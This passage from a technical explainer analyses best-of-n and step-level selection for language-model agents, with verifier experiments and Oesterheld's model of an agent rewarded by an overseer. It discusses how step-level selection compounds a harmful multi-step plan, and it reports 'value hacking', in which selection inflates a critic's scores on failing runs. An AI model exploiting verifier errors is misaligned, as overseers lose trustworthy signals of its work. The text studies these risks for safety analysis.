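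The quantilizer does worse than best-of-n in this table, but it did better in the previous section, where the comparison held the largest density ratio fixed. Best-of-n is nearly optimal only under a limit on KL divergence, which restricts the average change. A limit on the density ratio instead protects against the worst hidden harm.

That limit may not capture what a developer wants to preserve. In experiments with Anthropic's dialogue data, *BoNBoN* found large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. The paper considers it an advantage that best-of-n doesn't require estimating the divergence, because training against an inaccurate estimate can exploit its errors.

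For scores instead of percentiles, Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimum goes to zero as outputs get longer. They assume that the model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the score is a sum over tokens. With n = e^(mδ) samples, best-of-n produces texts with nearly the same proportions of each token as the optimum whose KL divergence from the model is mδ, so their average scores per token are nearly the same too. The formula J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β) implies that if a rule diverges from the model no more than the optimum does, and its average score is within ε of the optimum's, then its divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. For best-of-n, ε/m goes to zero as m grows, so the divergence per token does too.

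Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a score that is a sum over neighboring contexts. This removes the least realistic assumption, but the score from a verifier that judges whether a patch works isn't such a sum. The number of samples is also a problem, since a modest divergence of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens requires n = e^10, or about 22,000. And because the theorem concerns the divergence between the two distributions divided by m, the total divergence may still grow with length, but more slowly than m.

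Yang and colleagues also ran simulations on small problems with random models and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum did not exceed 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten, it stayed below 0.5. Random scores are rarely extreme, so these simulations don't cover the cases where the two rules differ most.

### Soft best-of-n and exact sampling

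A developer may want to sample from the KL-regularized optimum for the actual scores, but a language model can't easily do this token by token. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the correct probability of the next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

Soft best-of-n, the rule from the section on verifier errors, approximates the optimum by sampling whole outputs with k = 1/β. It correctly picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(s/β), but it divides by the sum of e^(s/β) over the n candidates instead of by n·Z. The approximation improves as the average of e^(s/β) over the candidates approaches Z.

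*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that the optimum's KL divergence from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

log(1 + v/n)

where v is the variance of e^(s/β) under π₀ divided by the square of its mean. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper also proves that no faster rate is possible in general. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

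(1/n) · ((e^x − e^(−x))/2)², with x = 1/(2β)

Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 requires about 140 samples with β = 0.5 and about 550,000 with β = 0.1. The guarantee is weakest when β is small, where soft best-of-n approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a different approximation, called Best-of-Poisson. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging over the random n turns the power t^(n−1) into an exponential, and the density ratio becomes

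(μt + 1) · e^(μ(t−1))

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, this rule needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the optimum to reach the same average score. For other score distributions it has the same limitation as best-of-n, since it also uses only the order of the scores.

The developer can sample exactly if they know an upper limit s_max on the score. The program draws one candidate at a time, accepts it with probability e^((s − s_max)/β), and returns the first one it accepts. This is what statisticians mean by rejection sampling. It takes e^(s_max/β)/Z draws on average, which is 4.5 in the two-patch example and 10 for uniform scores with β = 0.1. The number of draws becomes impractical when s_max is far above the scores that π₀ usually gets.

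### When the two rules diverge

Rare, very high scores affect best-of-n and KL-regularized optimization differently. Suppose the probability that a draw from π₀ scores above x is 1/x² for every x ≥ 1, which makes the average score 2. The top trillionth of draws then has an average score of two million. A rule that samples from this group once in 1,000 runs, and from π₀ otherwise, has an average score of about 2,000 and a KL divergence from π₀ of 0.02. Best-of-10 has an average score of 5.7 and a divergence of 1.40.

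A rule can reach any average score at any positive divergence by choosing from an even rarer group. Z is therefore infinite, and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum for any β. A language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so in practice the scores have a limit and an optimum exists, but it may depend almost entirely on a few extreme scores. If these are mostly verifier errors, a small KL divergence gives little protection against them. In the example, the rule makes the top group a billion times as likely as π₀ does at a divergence of 0.02, while best-of-10 can make anything at most ten times as likely.

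The rules can also differ when there are only a few distinct scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs, for which best-of-n is far from the optimal trade-off until n reaches about 50. The table shows the output probabilities under best-of-n with n = 5 and under the KL-regularized optimum with the same KL divergence, about 0.60.

| Score of the output | π₀ | Best-of-5 | KL optimum |
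|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 75% | 24% | 41% |
| 0.164 | 20% | 54% | 18% |
| 0.820 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| Average score | 0.086 | 0.277 | 0.373 |

Most of best-of-5's KL divergence from π₀ comes from making the middle output more likely, because that output outranks three-quarters of draws from π₀. But its score is barely higher than the lowest output's, so the KL-regularized optimum makes it slightly less likely than π₀ does and puts the extra probability on the best output.

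When there are only two scores, such as pass and fail, every n has a β for which best-of-n and the KL-regularized optimum give the same distribution. Both divide probability among the passing actions in proportion to π₀. But that β differs between tasks, because the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β) on every task, while the multiplier for best-of-n depends on how often draws pass. Best-of-10 multiplies the odds by 1,023 on a task where half of all draws pass, and by only 10.5 on one where 1% pass. It therefore matches the optimum for β = 0.14 on the easier task and β = 0.43 on the harder one.

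### Adding another option

The two rules also respond differently when a new action becomes available. Luce's axiom, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the odds between any two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The KL-regularized optimum satisfies it. Dividing π_β(a) by π_β(b) cancels Z and leaves

(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · e^((s(a) − s(b))/β)

which involves no other action. The only condition is that the new action doesn't change how often π₀ proposes a relative to b.

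Best-of-n violates the axiom. Let n = 2, let A be better than B, and suppose π₀ proposes both equally often. B wins only if both draws are B, which has probability 1/4. Now add a third action C, worse than both and proposed as often as each of them. A wins if it appears at least once, with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. C wins only if both draws are C, with probability 1/9. That leaves 1/3 for B, so adding C has raised B's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/3.

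This happens because some draws that could have produced A now produce C. The log-percentile utility shows the same effect. Adding C raises the fraction of draws that are no better than B from 1/2 to 2/3, while the fraction for A stays at 1, so B gains utility relative to A.

The result violates regularity, which is a weaker condition than Luce's. Under regularity, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Every random-utility model satisfies this condition. In such a model, the options' utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on which options are available, and the agent chooses the available option with the highest utility. Whenever B has the highest utility among A, B and C, it also has the highest among A and B, so adding C can't make B more likely to be chosen. Giving unsampled actions a utility of minus infinity doesn't turn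 best-of-n into a random-utility model, because the probability that A goes unsampled, and therefore the distribution of its utility, depends on whether C is available.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose a model that looks much like best-of-n and does satisfy regularity. Their agent considers each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best option it has considered. The probability of choosing a is therefore

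γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b)), multiplied over all options b that are better than a

Worse options don't appear in this formula, so adding one doesn't change the probability of choosing any better option. If the agent considers no option, it takes a default, such as leaving a shop without buying anything. In the table, the KL optimum uses weights e^(s/β) of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the last row uses γ = 1/2 for every option.

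| Rule | A and B available | A, B and C available |
|---|---|---|
| KL optimum | A 75%, B 25% | A 69%, B 23%, C 8% |
| Best-of-2 | A 75%, B 25% | A 56%, B 33%, C 11% |
| Random consideration | A 50%, B 25%, default 25% | A 50%, B 25%, C 12.5%, default 12.5% |

The last two rows differ because best-of-n fixes the number of draws. Each draw that goes to one option leaves fewer for the others, whereas in Manzini and Mariotti's model each option enters the candidate set independently. Best-of-n would become a case of their model if the number of draws were a Poisson variable with a mean proportional to the total weight of the available options, because the options would then enter the set independently.

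Satisfying Luce's axiom can be a disadvantage. Manzini and Mariotti discuss economist Gérard Debreu's example of a traveler choosing between a train and a blue bus. If the traveler is equally likely to choose either and a red bus becomes available, the axiom keeps the odds between the train and the blue bus even. Treating the buses alike then lowers the train's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, although a bus's color shouldn't matter to someone who prefers the train. A KL-regularized agent has the same problem if a trivially different copy of a patch adds to the patch's total weight under π₀, but not if the copies share the original's weight.

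Best-of-n belongs to a broader class of models from economics. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) allows the probability of considering a given set of options to depend on what is available, as long as removing an option outside the set doesn't make the agent less likely to consider exactly that set. Best-of-n meets this condition because removing an action raises the proposal probabilities of all the others by the same factor. The class allows violations of regularity, in which adding an option makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, but *Attention Overload* (2021) notes that this can't happen to the best option, only to lower-ranked ones.

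Adding worse actions to the proposals can make best-of-n much less likely to choose the best action, even if the verifier ranks every action correctly. With n = 10 and two equally likely actions, the better one is chosen 99.9% of the time. Adding eight worse actions, so that all ten are equally likely, lowers this to 65% and raises the second-best action's chance from 0.1% to 24%. Restoring the best action's chance to 99.9% would take 66 samples. A developer who broadens the prompt to get more varied proposals can therefore end up with worse choices.

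## What changes when an agent applies the rule at every step?

An agent can apply best-of-n to a multi-step task in two ways. In trajectory-level selection, it completes n separate runs, called trajectories, and keeps the one with the highest score. In step-level selection, it samples n possible next actions, carries out the one with the highest score, observes the result, and repeats until the run ends.

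For a ten-step task with n = 4, selecting among whole runs and selecting among actions at each step both generate 40 steps. Suppose π₀ gets each step right with probability 0.8, one wrong step ruins the run, and the verifier makes no mistakes. A single run succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, so at least one of four whole runs succeeds 37% of the time. With step-level selection, a step fails only if all four candidate actions are wrong, which has probability 0.2^4 = 0.0016, so the run succeeds 98% of the time. Step-level selection can therefore build a sequence of good steps that π₀ would seldom produce in one run, but if the verifier is faulty, it can also build an equally unlikely sequence of bad steps.

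### How the bounds compound

Selecting among n whole trajectories caps the density ratio of each trajectory at n, whereas selecting among n actions at every step caps the ratio of each action at n. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The response probabilities cancel in the density ratio, leaving the product of the action ratios, so step-level selection caps the ratio of a T-step trajectory at n^T. The KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the average divergences at each step.

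| Ten steps, n = 4 | Trajectory-level | Step-level |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 40 | 40 |
| Cap on a trajectory's density ratio | 4 | 4^10 ≈ 1,050,000 |
| Upper bound on KL divergence | 0.64 | 6.4 |

Trajectory-level selection would need about 1,575 runs, or nearly 16,000 steps, to have a KL bound of 6.4.

This weakens any safety argument that relies on the agent staying close to π₀. Suppose a harmful plan requires a particular action at each of ten steps, π₀ proposes each of these actions with probability 1/4, and the verifier always ranks them first. A single run of π₀ completes the plan about once in a million times, and trajectory-level selection raises this to at most four in a million. Step-level selection takes each required action with probability 1 − (3/4)^4 ≈ 0.68, so it completes the plan 2.2% of the time, about 23,000 times as often as π₀.

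Compounding matters less when a single action is enough to do the harm. If π₀ takes a dangerous action with probability at most p in every state, step-level selection does so with probability at most np at each step and at most nTp over a run of T steps. Trajectory-level selection has the same bound over the run. But the step-level bound requires the limit p to hold in every state the agent might reach, including states that π₀ rarely reaches on its own. Tests of ordinary runs from π₀ provide little evidence about those states.

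Selecting longer blocks of actions reduces the compounding. In *DiVeR* (2026), a robot samples several "chunks" of consecutive movements, and a learned verifier picks one for the robot to carry out. If ten steps are split into two chunks of five, the cap for n = 4 is 4² = 16.

### What a step score has to estimate

The return of a run is its total utility, which in many agent tasks is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let s be the current state, meaning the task and everything the agent has done and observed so far. Two quantities describe how well π₀ does from there:

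- V₀(s) is the expected return if the agent follows π₀ from state s.
- Q₀(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π₀.

V₀(s) is the average of Q₀(s, a) over actions drawn from π₀. If the verifier's score is exactly Q₀(s, a), step-level selection is at least as good as π₀ in every state. The proof has two parts:

1. The largest of n numbers is at least as large as the first one. The average of the highest Q₀ among n candidates is therefore at least the average Q₀ of a single draw, which is V₀(s). So selecting once and then following π₀ is at least as good as following π₀ throughout.
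2. Compare an agent that selects for k steps and then follows π₀ with one that selects for k + 1 steps. They behave identically for the first k steps. From the state they have reached, the second agent selects once more, which by part 1 is at least as good. Each extra step of selection therefore maintains or raises the expected return, until selection covers the whole run.

As with a single choice, only the order of the scores within each state matters.

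The result is a sampled version of the policy improvement theorem from reinforcement learning. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a weaker condition that allows for mistakes. They prove that the agent does at least as well as π₀ if the selected actions have an average advantage of zero or more, where an action's advantage, Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s), is the amount by which it beats π₀'s average. This is because, when V₀ is the chance of success, each selected action changes that chance by its advantage, so the expected gain over the whole run is the sum of the advantages.

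This condition averages over the states that the selecting agent visits. Runs from π₀ mostly contain other states, so good accuracy on the training distribution doesn't guarantee an improvement when the verifier is trained on those runs.

Some step-level verifiers estimate something other than Q₀. *VeriSpace* (2026) scores a robot arm's possible movements by whether they are spatially valid and bring the arm closer to its goal. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) uses a verifier that gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each action, and scores the action by the fraction of yeses. Such scores may rank actions well, but the proof doesn't cover them. A movement can bring a robot closer to an object while making it impossible to grasp.

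### Expected-Max Q-learning

Even an exact Q₀ is a flawed score because it is calculated as if the agent will follow π₀ after the current action, when the program will keep selecting. Suppose a coding agent can apply a quick fix that works with probability 0.5, or start a redesign that needs two more correct steps. π₀ gets each of those steps right with probability 0.6, so Q₀ is 0.5 for the quick fix and 0.6² = 0.36 for the redesign, and the program picks the quick fix. But if the program selects the best of four candidates at each later step, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4^4 = 0.974, and the redesign works 95% of the time. The agent still does at least as well as π₀, but it misses a much better option.

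Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, define a score that takes later selection into account. Expected-Max Q-learning starts with any estimate Q and repeatedly replaces it with

r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, aᵢ′) over i = 1, …, n]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor below 1. The expectation is over the next state s′ and over n actions aᵢ′ drawn from π₀ in that state. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, the estimates converge to a single function Qₙ. Qₙ is the exact expected return of an agent that draws n actions from π₀ at every step and takes the one with the highest Qₙ, so the score applies to the policy the agent follows. In the example, the redesign has a Q₄ of 0.95 before discounting, and the program picks it.

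With n = 1, the method gives Q₀. As n grows, Qₙ never falls, and it approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions π₀ can produce. The limit requires bounded rewards and a probability of proposing an optimal action that stays above some positive level in every state. For finite n, let Δ be the largest expected loss in any state from having only n samples instead of every action π₀ can produce. Qₙ then falls short of the limit by at most

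γ/(1 − γ) · Δ

With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99, so a loss of 0.001 per choice can add up to about 0.1 over a long run.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behavior from simulated robots and similar tasks. They trained one model, which served as π₀, to imitate the recorded actions, and trained others to estimate Qₙ. Five candidates were often enough. For a simulated runner whose records contained only random actions, picking the best of five random actions raised the return from 0 to about 2,000.

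Ghasemipour and colleagues varied n from 5 to 400. Returns rose with n on some datasets but tended to fall on those that combined mediocre and expert behavior. They suggest that errors in the value estimates could explain the fall. The update itself takes a maximum over estimates, so an overestimate in one state can inflate the values of earlier states. To counter this, they trained several value models and used the lowest estimate, which apparently wasn't always enough.

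### Experiments with language-model agents

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025), Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues compared both kinds of selection using the same verifier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B as a coding agent and trained a 70-billion-parameter critic to estimate Q₀, using 80,000 of the agent's successful and unsuccessful runs. The table shows success rates on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents that stopped without submitting a solution could restart up to ten times.

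| Selection | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Step-level, 4 candidates | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Trajectory-level, 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Step-level and trajectory-level, 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Trajectory-level, 10 runs | 37.6% | not tested |
| Step-level and trajectory-level, 10 runs | 44.1% | not tested |

Combining the two methods worked best with both models. Step-level selection improves the runs, and trajectory-level selection then chooses among them after their results are visible. The critic was trained without any GPT-4o runs but still helped GPT-4o. There were only 50 tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

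Zainullina and colleagues found that gains from step-level selection stopped at about eight candidates. They think the critic could no longer distinguish good actions from slightly better ones at that point. Gains from trajectory-level selection did not plateau in the range they tested. Step-level selection also raised the critic's average scores for runs that failed. They call this "value hacking" and suggest retraining the critic on the misleading runs that selection produces.

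In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on nine tasks, including web shopping, household chores in a text simulation and tool use. For training targets, they built search trees on three of the tasks and estimated the value of each state from simulated continuations. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the agent, using the reward model to select the best of five trajectories raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5. A step-level beam search, which kept the five best partial runs at each step and sampled five continuations of each, scored 63.3.

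The beam search considered 25 candidates per step and trajectory-level selection considered only five, so the beam search's 1.8-point lead isn't a fair measure of the difference between the methods. It also scored lower on four of the nine tasks. The choice of verifier mattered more. When Xia and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to judge the five trajectories, the average was 52.1, slightly worse than with no selection. On a set of planning puzzles, the tree-trained reward model kept improving results as the number of trajectories rose to 128, while one trained only on final outcomes eventually made them worse.

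Bhandari and colleagues prompted stronger models to act as judges instead of training a verifier. At every step, the judge read all the candidate actions and picked the one most likely to make progress. They tested two agents, K2-Horizon-375B and Qwen3.6-35B, on Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows averages over two judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Candidates per step | K2-Horizon | Qwen3.6 |
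|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 55.2% |

Doubling the candidates from four to eight helped only the weaker agent, and two candidates were hardly better than one. Selection also shortened the runs by 40–50%, partly because the judges rejected actions that repeated a failed command. Even so, the agent and judge together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Both judges can solve over 80% of the benchmark's tasks on their own, so some of the gain probably comes from their being more capable than the agents. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge no more capable than the agent would help.

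### Selecting only at some steps

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ask whether selection is worth its cost at every step. Their 4-billion-parameter verifier scores the agent's first proposed action, and the agent carries out that action if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the program samples alternatives and takes the valid action with the highest score. They compare this method with others on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are multiples of the cost without selection.

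| Selection | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Best of 3 trajectories, judged by the agent's model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, judged by the agent's model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small verifier | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Some steps, trained small verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
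| Best of 3 trajectories, perfect verifier | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The trained verifier triggered selection at fewer than 4% of steps and matched or beat the more expensive methods. The differences are small, however. Repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about one percentage point, and Zou and colleagues tuned the threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the 500 test tasks. The cost figures also leave out the cost of running the small verifier. It is clearer that selecting at every step gained almost nothing when the agent's own model was the judge, although it more than tripled the cost.

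Selecting at fewer steps also limits the compounding. If the first action fails the threshold with probability F, the density ratio at that step is at most 1 + (n − 1)·F, because the agent draws extra candidates only when the first action fails. With n = 3 and F = 0.034 in every state, the bound over 46 steps is about 21. Selecting at all 46 steps would give a bound of 3^46, or about 10^22.

Selection can't help at a step where every candidate is bad. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize unproductive actions and write replacements. Across six benchmarks and three small Qwen agents, this method raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the strongest alternative, and it beat both step-level and trajectory-level selection from three candidates. But the replacements don't come from π₀, so the cap of n per step no longer applies.

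### Robots

A robot's policy may produce candidates too similar for selection to matter. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) reports that some policies trained on a single task become almost deterministic, which reduces best-of-n to best-of-1. Its remedy was to stop training early, at the risk of a worse policy.

Other systems create variety by altering the samples. *RoboMonkey* (2025) adds random noise to them and finds that, with a perfect verifier, the error of the chosen candidate keeps falling as the number of candidates grows. In *RoVer* (2025), the verifier also predicts a direction in which to adjust each movement, and the program adds the adjusted versions to the candidate set.

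Once two runs take different actions, the robot's later observations and proposed movements also differ, so it is hard to tell which individual choices caused a difference between the runs. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a simple control for the effect of the scores. Both conditions sample two candidates, but the control picks one at random instead of using the verifier. Random choice gives the same distribution of actions as drawing one candidate, so a better result with the verifier must come from its ranking, not the extra sampling.

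### Predicting outcomes before scoring

A step-level verifier has to score an action before its result is known, so one approach is to predict the result first. Zou and colleagues collected training data by carrying out alternative actions in copies of a software project and recording what happened. GPT-5.6 then graded the actions after seeing these results. The small verifier learned to predict an action's effect and score the action without seeing the result. At run time, it predicts in writing how each candidate action would change the project, then scores it. None of the reported variants removes only this prediction, so its contribution is unknown.

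Predicting outcomes brings the procedure closer to computing expected utility, but a single predicted outcome isn't enough. In the earlier example, the most likely outcome of patch A is a fixed bug, so a verifier that scores only that outcome leaves out the 10% chance of corrupted data. Sampling many outcomes and averaging their utilities would include it, provided the simulator produces such failures about as often as they really happen.

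*Agent-Editing World Model* questions the value of simulating tool responses. Search results and test output depend on details the model doesn't have, so a simulation can introduce false evidence, and the agent can get the real response by running the tool. In a related test, Xia and colleagues gave their reward model the real result of a run's last action, and the average score rose only from 61.5 to 62.0. The test covered only the final action of completed runs, when earlier results were already available, so a step-level verifier might benefit more.

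### Actions that cannot be undone

Running a tool to see what happens is a good substitute for simulating it only if the agent can undo the effects. Trajectory-level selection has the same requirement, because the agent carries out all n runs before the program chooses one. If each run sends an email to a customer, best-of-4 sends four emails, and the customer still receives the emails from the three discarded runs. The expected harm from such actions is n times that of π₀, even with a perfect verifier.

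Zainullina and colleagues call an environment "non-serializable" if a program can't save and restore its state. They include Docker containers, the isolated environments in which many coding agents work, because restoring a container can break its running processes. Repeating all earlier actions in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state. Methods that return to an intermediate state and try another branch, such as tree search, therefore don't work reliably. Trajectory-level selection is still possible because an agent can start each run in a fresh container.

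An agent on a person's own computer usually can't complete n runs in separate copies of its environment because, as Bhandari and colleagues point out, the environment is the user's machine itself. Step-level selection needs only one copy, because the program carries out only the selected action. *Mid-Harness* (2026) applies this to command-line agents by placing the verifier between the model and the software that executes its commands. The verifier receives the task, the history and the proposed commands, but not the model's reasoning for them.

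The drawback of selecting at every step is that the verifier must predict what a trajectory-level verifier can observe. A developer can combine the two methods when part of the task can be reset. For example, a coding agent can complete several runs in separate containers and choose among the tested patches, then use step-level selection for actions that take effect outside the containers, such as deploying the patch.

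## Whose decision theory does the whole system follow?

In best-of-n, π₀ proposes the options, the verifier scores them, and the code picks the one with the highest score. A decision theory also specifies how an action's expected utility depends on the probabilities of its outcomes. The code never handles outcomes or probabilities, so any decision theory the system follows must be implicit in the verifier's scores or in the options π₀ proposes.

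### Newcomb's problem

Expected utility weights each outcome by P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given the action. Decision theorists disagree about how to read this probability when an action is evidence about something it can't affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose these forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

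Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, so the action counts as evidence about the state of the world. The opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both.

- **One box:** 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- **Two boxes:** 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It replaces P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a, which removes any link between the action and its usual causes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the choice can't change the probability p that the box is full.

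- **One box:** p × $1,000,000
- **Two boxes:** p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes are worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

Causal and evidential decision theory agree about most actions, because an action is usually connected with an outcome only through its effects. Oesterheld (2019) argues in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that AI may make the exceptions more common. Developers often run many copies of the same program. If two copies face the same choice, what one does is strong evidence of what the other does, even if neither can affect the other.

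### An agent and its overseer

Oesterheld asks which decision theory describes an agent that tries to maximize its reward from an overseer. In his model, the agent takes an action a. The overseer sees the action, may also make an observation o of the world, and then gives the agent a reward r, which estimates the utility U of everything that happens. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and may have further information e about how to calculate the reward.

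The overseer and the agent each have a decision theory. The overseer can estimate utility with the evidential formula E[U | e, a, o] or the causal formula E[U | e, do(a), o]. The agent can choose the action with the highest E[r | a] or the highest E[r | do(a)]. Oesterheld works out which theory the whole system follows in two extreme cases.

In the first case, the overseer sees so much of the world that knowing the action would not change its estimate. In Newcomb's problem, this happens if the overseer sees how much money the agent received. The reward then equals the money under either of the overseer's formulas, so the agent faces the original problem, in which an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two.

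In the second case, the overseer sees only the action. An evidential overseer gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two. The overseer calculates the reward from the action, so the action now causes the reward, and even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer gives 1,000 more for two boxes, so both kinds of agent take two.

| What the overseer sees | Agent | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
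|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Evidential | One box | One box |
| The payoff | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Only the action | Evidential | One box | Two boxes |
| Only the action | Causal | One box | Two boxes |

The general proof uses the law of total expectation. If the agent averages the overseer's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, the extra information e averages out, leaving E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], depending on whose decision theory the system follows.

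Oesterheld analyzes only the two extremes, but a similar calculation covers mixtures of them. Suppose a causal agent has an evidential overseer, who sees the payoff with probability m and otherwise sees only the action. Taking one box instead of two lowers the agent's reward by 1,000 if the overseer sees the payoff and raises it by 799,000 if not, so the agent takes one box unless m is above 799/800. If the agent is evidential and the overseer is causal, the agent takes one box whenever m is above 1/800. With these payoffs, the evidential component determines the choice for nearly all values of m because the difference in reward it calculates is 799 times as large.

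A causal overseer who sees only the action must choose between rewards that accurately forecast the agent's winnings and rewards that get the agent to take both boxes. Once the agent has taken both, even a causal decision theorist expects the opaque box to be empty, so the most accurate estimate of the agent's winnings is $101,000. But if the overseer bases rewards on such estimates, the agent will take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake.

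### Applying the result to best-of-n

A verifier that scores actions before the program carries them out is like an overseer who sees only the action. Oesterheld's result then implies that the decision theory implicit in the scores determines what the system does. This is an inference, because his model includes neither random proposals nor a learned verifier. However, the argument is simpler for best-of-n, because the argmax only compares scores already computed, whereas Oesterheld's agent has to predict its reward and can do so causally or evidentially. If the verifier scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000, the program one-boxes whenever that option is among the candidates.

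But π₀ may seldom propose taking one box. If it does so 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of 16 samples proposes it is 0.56. With evidential scores, the system then takes one box 56% of the time and two boxes otherwise, for average winnings of about $548,000, compared with about $141,000 for a single draw from π₀. With causal scores, the system takes one box only if all 16 samples propose it, which practically never happens.

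The system with evidential scores doesn't consistently follow either theory. Its verifier always scores one-boxing higher, but the system still takes two boxes 44% of the time, so someone who saw only its choices might wrongly conclude that the verifier scores both options about equally. Raising the share of one-box choices to 95% would take 59 samples.

### Learning from logged outcomes

Developers rarely choose a decision theory for a verifier. They train it on records of actions and their results. If the loss is squared error, the verifier learns the average result for each kind of input. This average is a conditional expectation, so it resembles the formula used in evidential decision theory. But it reflects the choices of the people or programs that produced the records, and those choices may have been evidence of things that the new system's choices are not.

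Suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, and engineers can tell which is which. They use a quick patch for 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, and a careful rewrite for the rest. The verifier's input includes the fix but not the difficulty of the bug.

| | Success on easy bugs | Success on hard bugs | Success in the records | Success if used for every bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
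| Quick patch | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |
| Careful rewrite | 95% | 50% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

The rewrite is better for both easy and hard bugs, but a verifier trained on the records scores the quick patch higher because engineers tended to choose it for easy bugs. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning it influences both the choice of fix and the result. An evidential decision theorist wouldn't recommend the quick patch either, because when a program can't see a bug's difficulty, its choice of the quick patch isn't evidence that the bug is easy.

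The causal and conditional averages are equal if the verifier's input includes everything that influenced both the recorded choice and the result. A developer can ensure this by sampling the training actions from π₀ and giving the verifier the same prompt that π₀ received. Two samples for the same prompt then differ only because of random numbers, which are unrelated to the bug's difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues trained their mathematics verifier on data of this kind, but records of human work don't have this guarantee.

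### When others predict the system

Random sampling doesn't settle the question if other people or programs respond to how the system usually behaves. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* and give the example of self-driving cars. A trial that switches cars at random between careful and aggressive driving might favor careful driving, because other drivers don't know which style a car is using that day. Once a careful model is common and well known, other drivers may cut it off, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

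In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability with which the agent takes each action, but not which action it will draw. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the agent's probability of taking only that box. For any fixed policy, the action drawn is therefore independent of the box's contents. With the usual amounts of money, taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more on average in records from a single model, and a verifier trained on those records would learn to rank two-boxing higher, as causal decision theory does.

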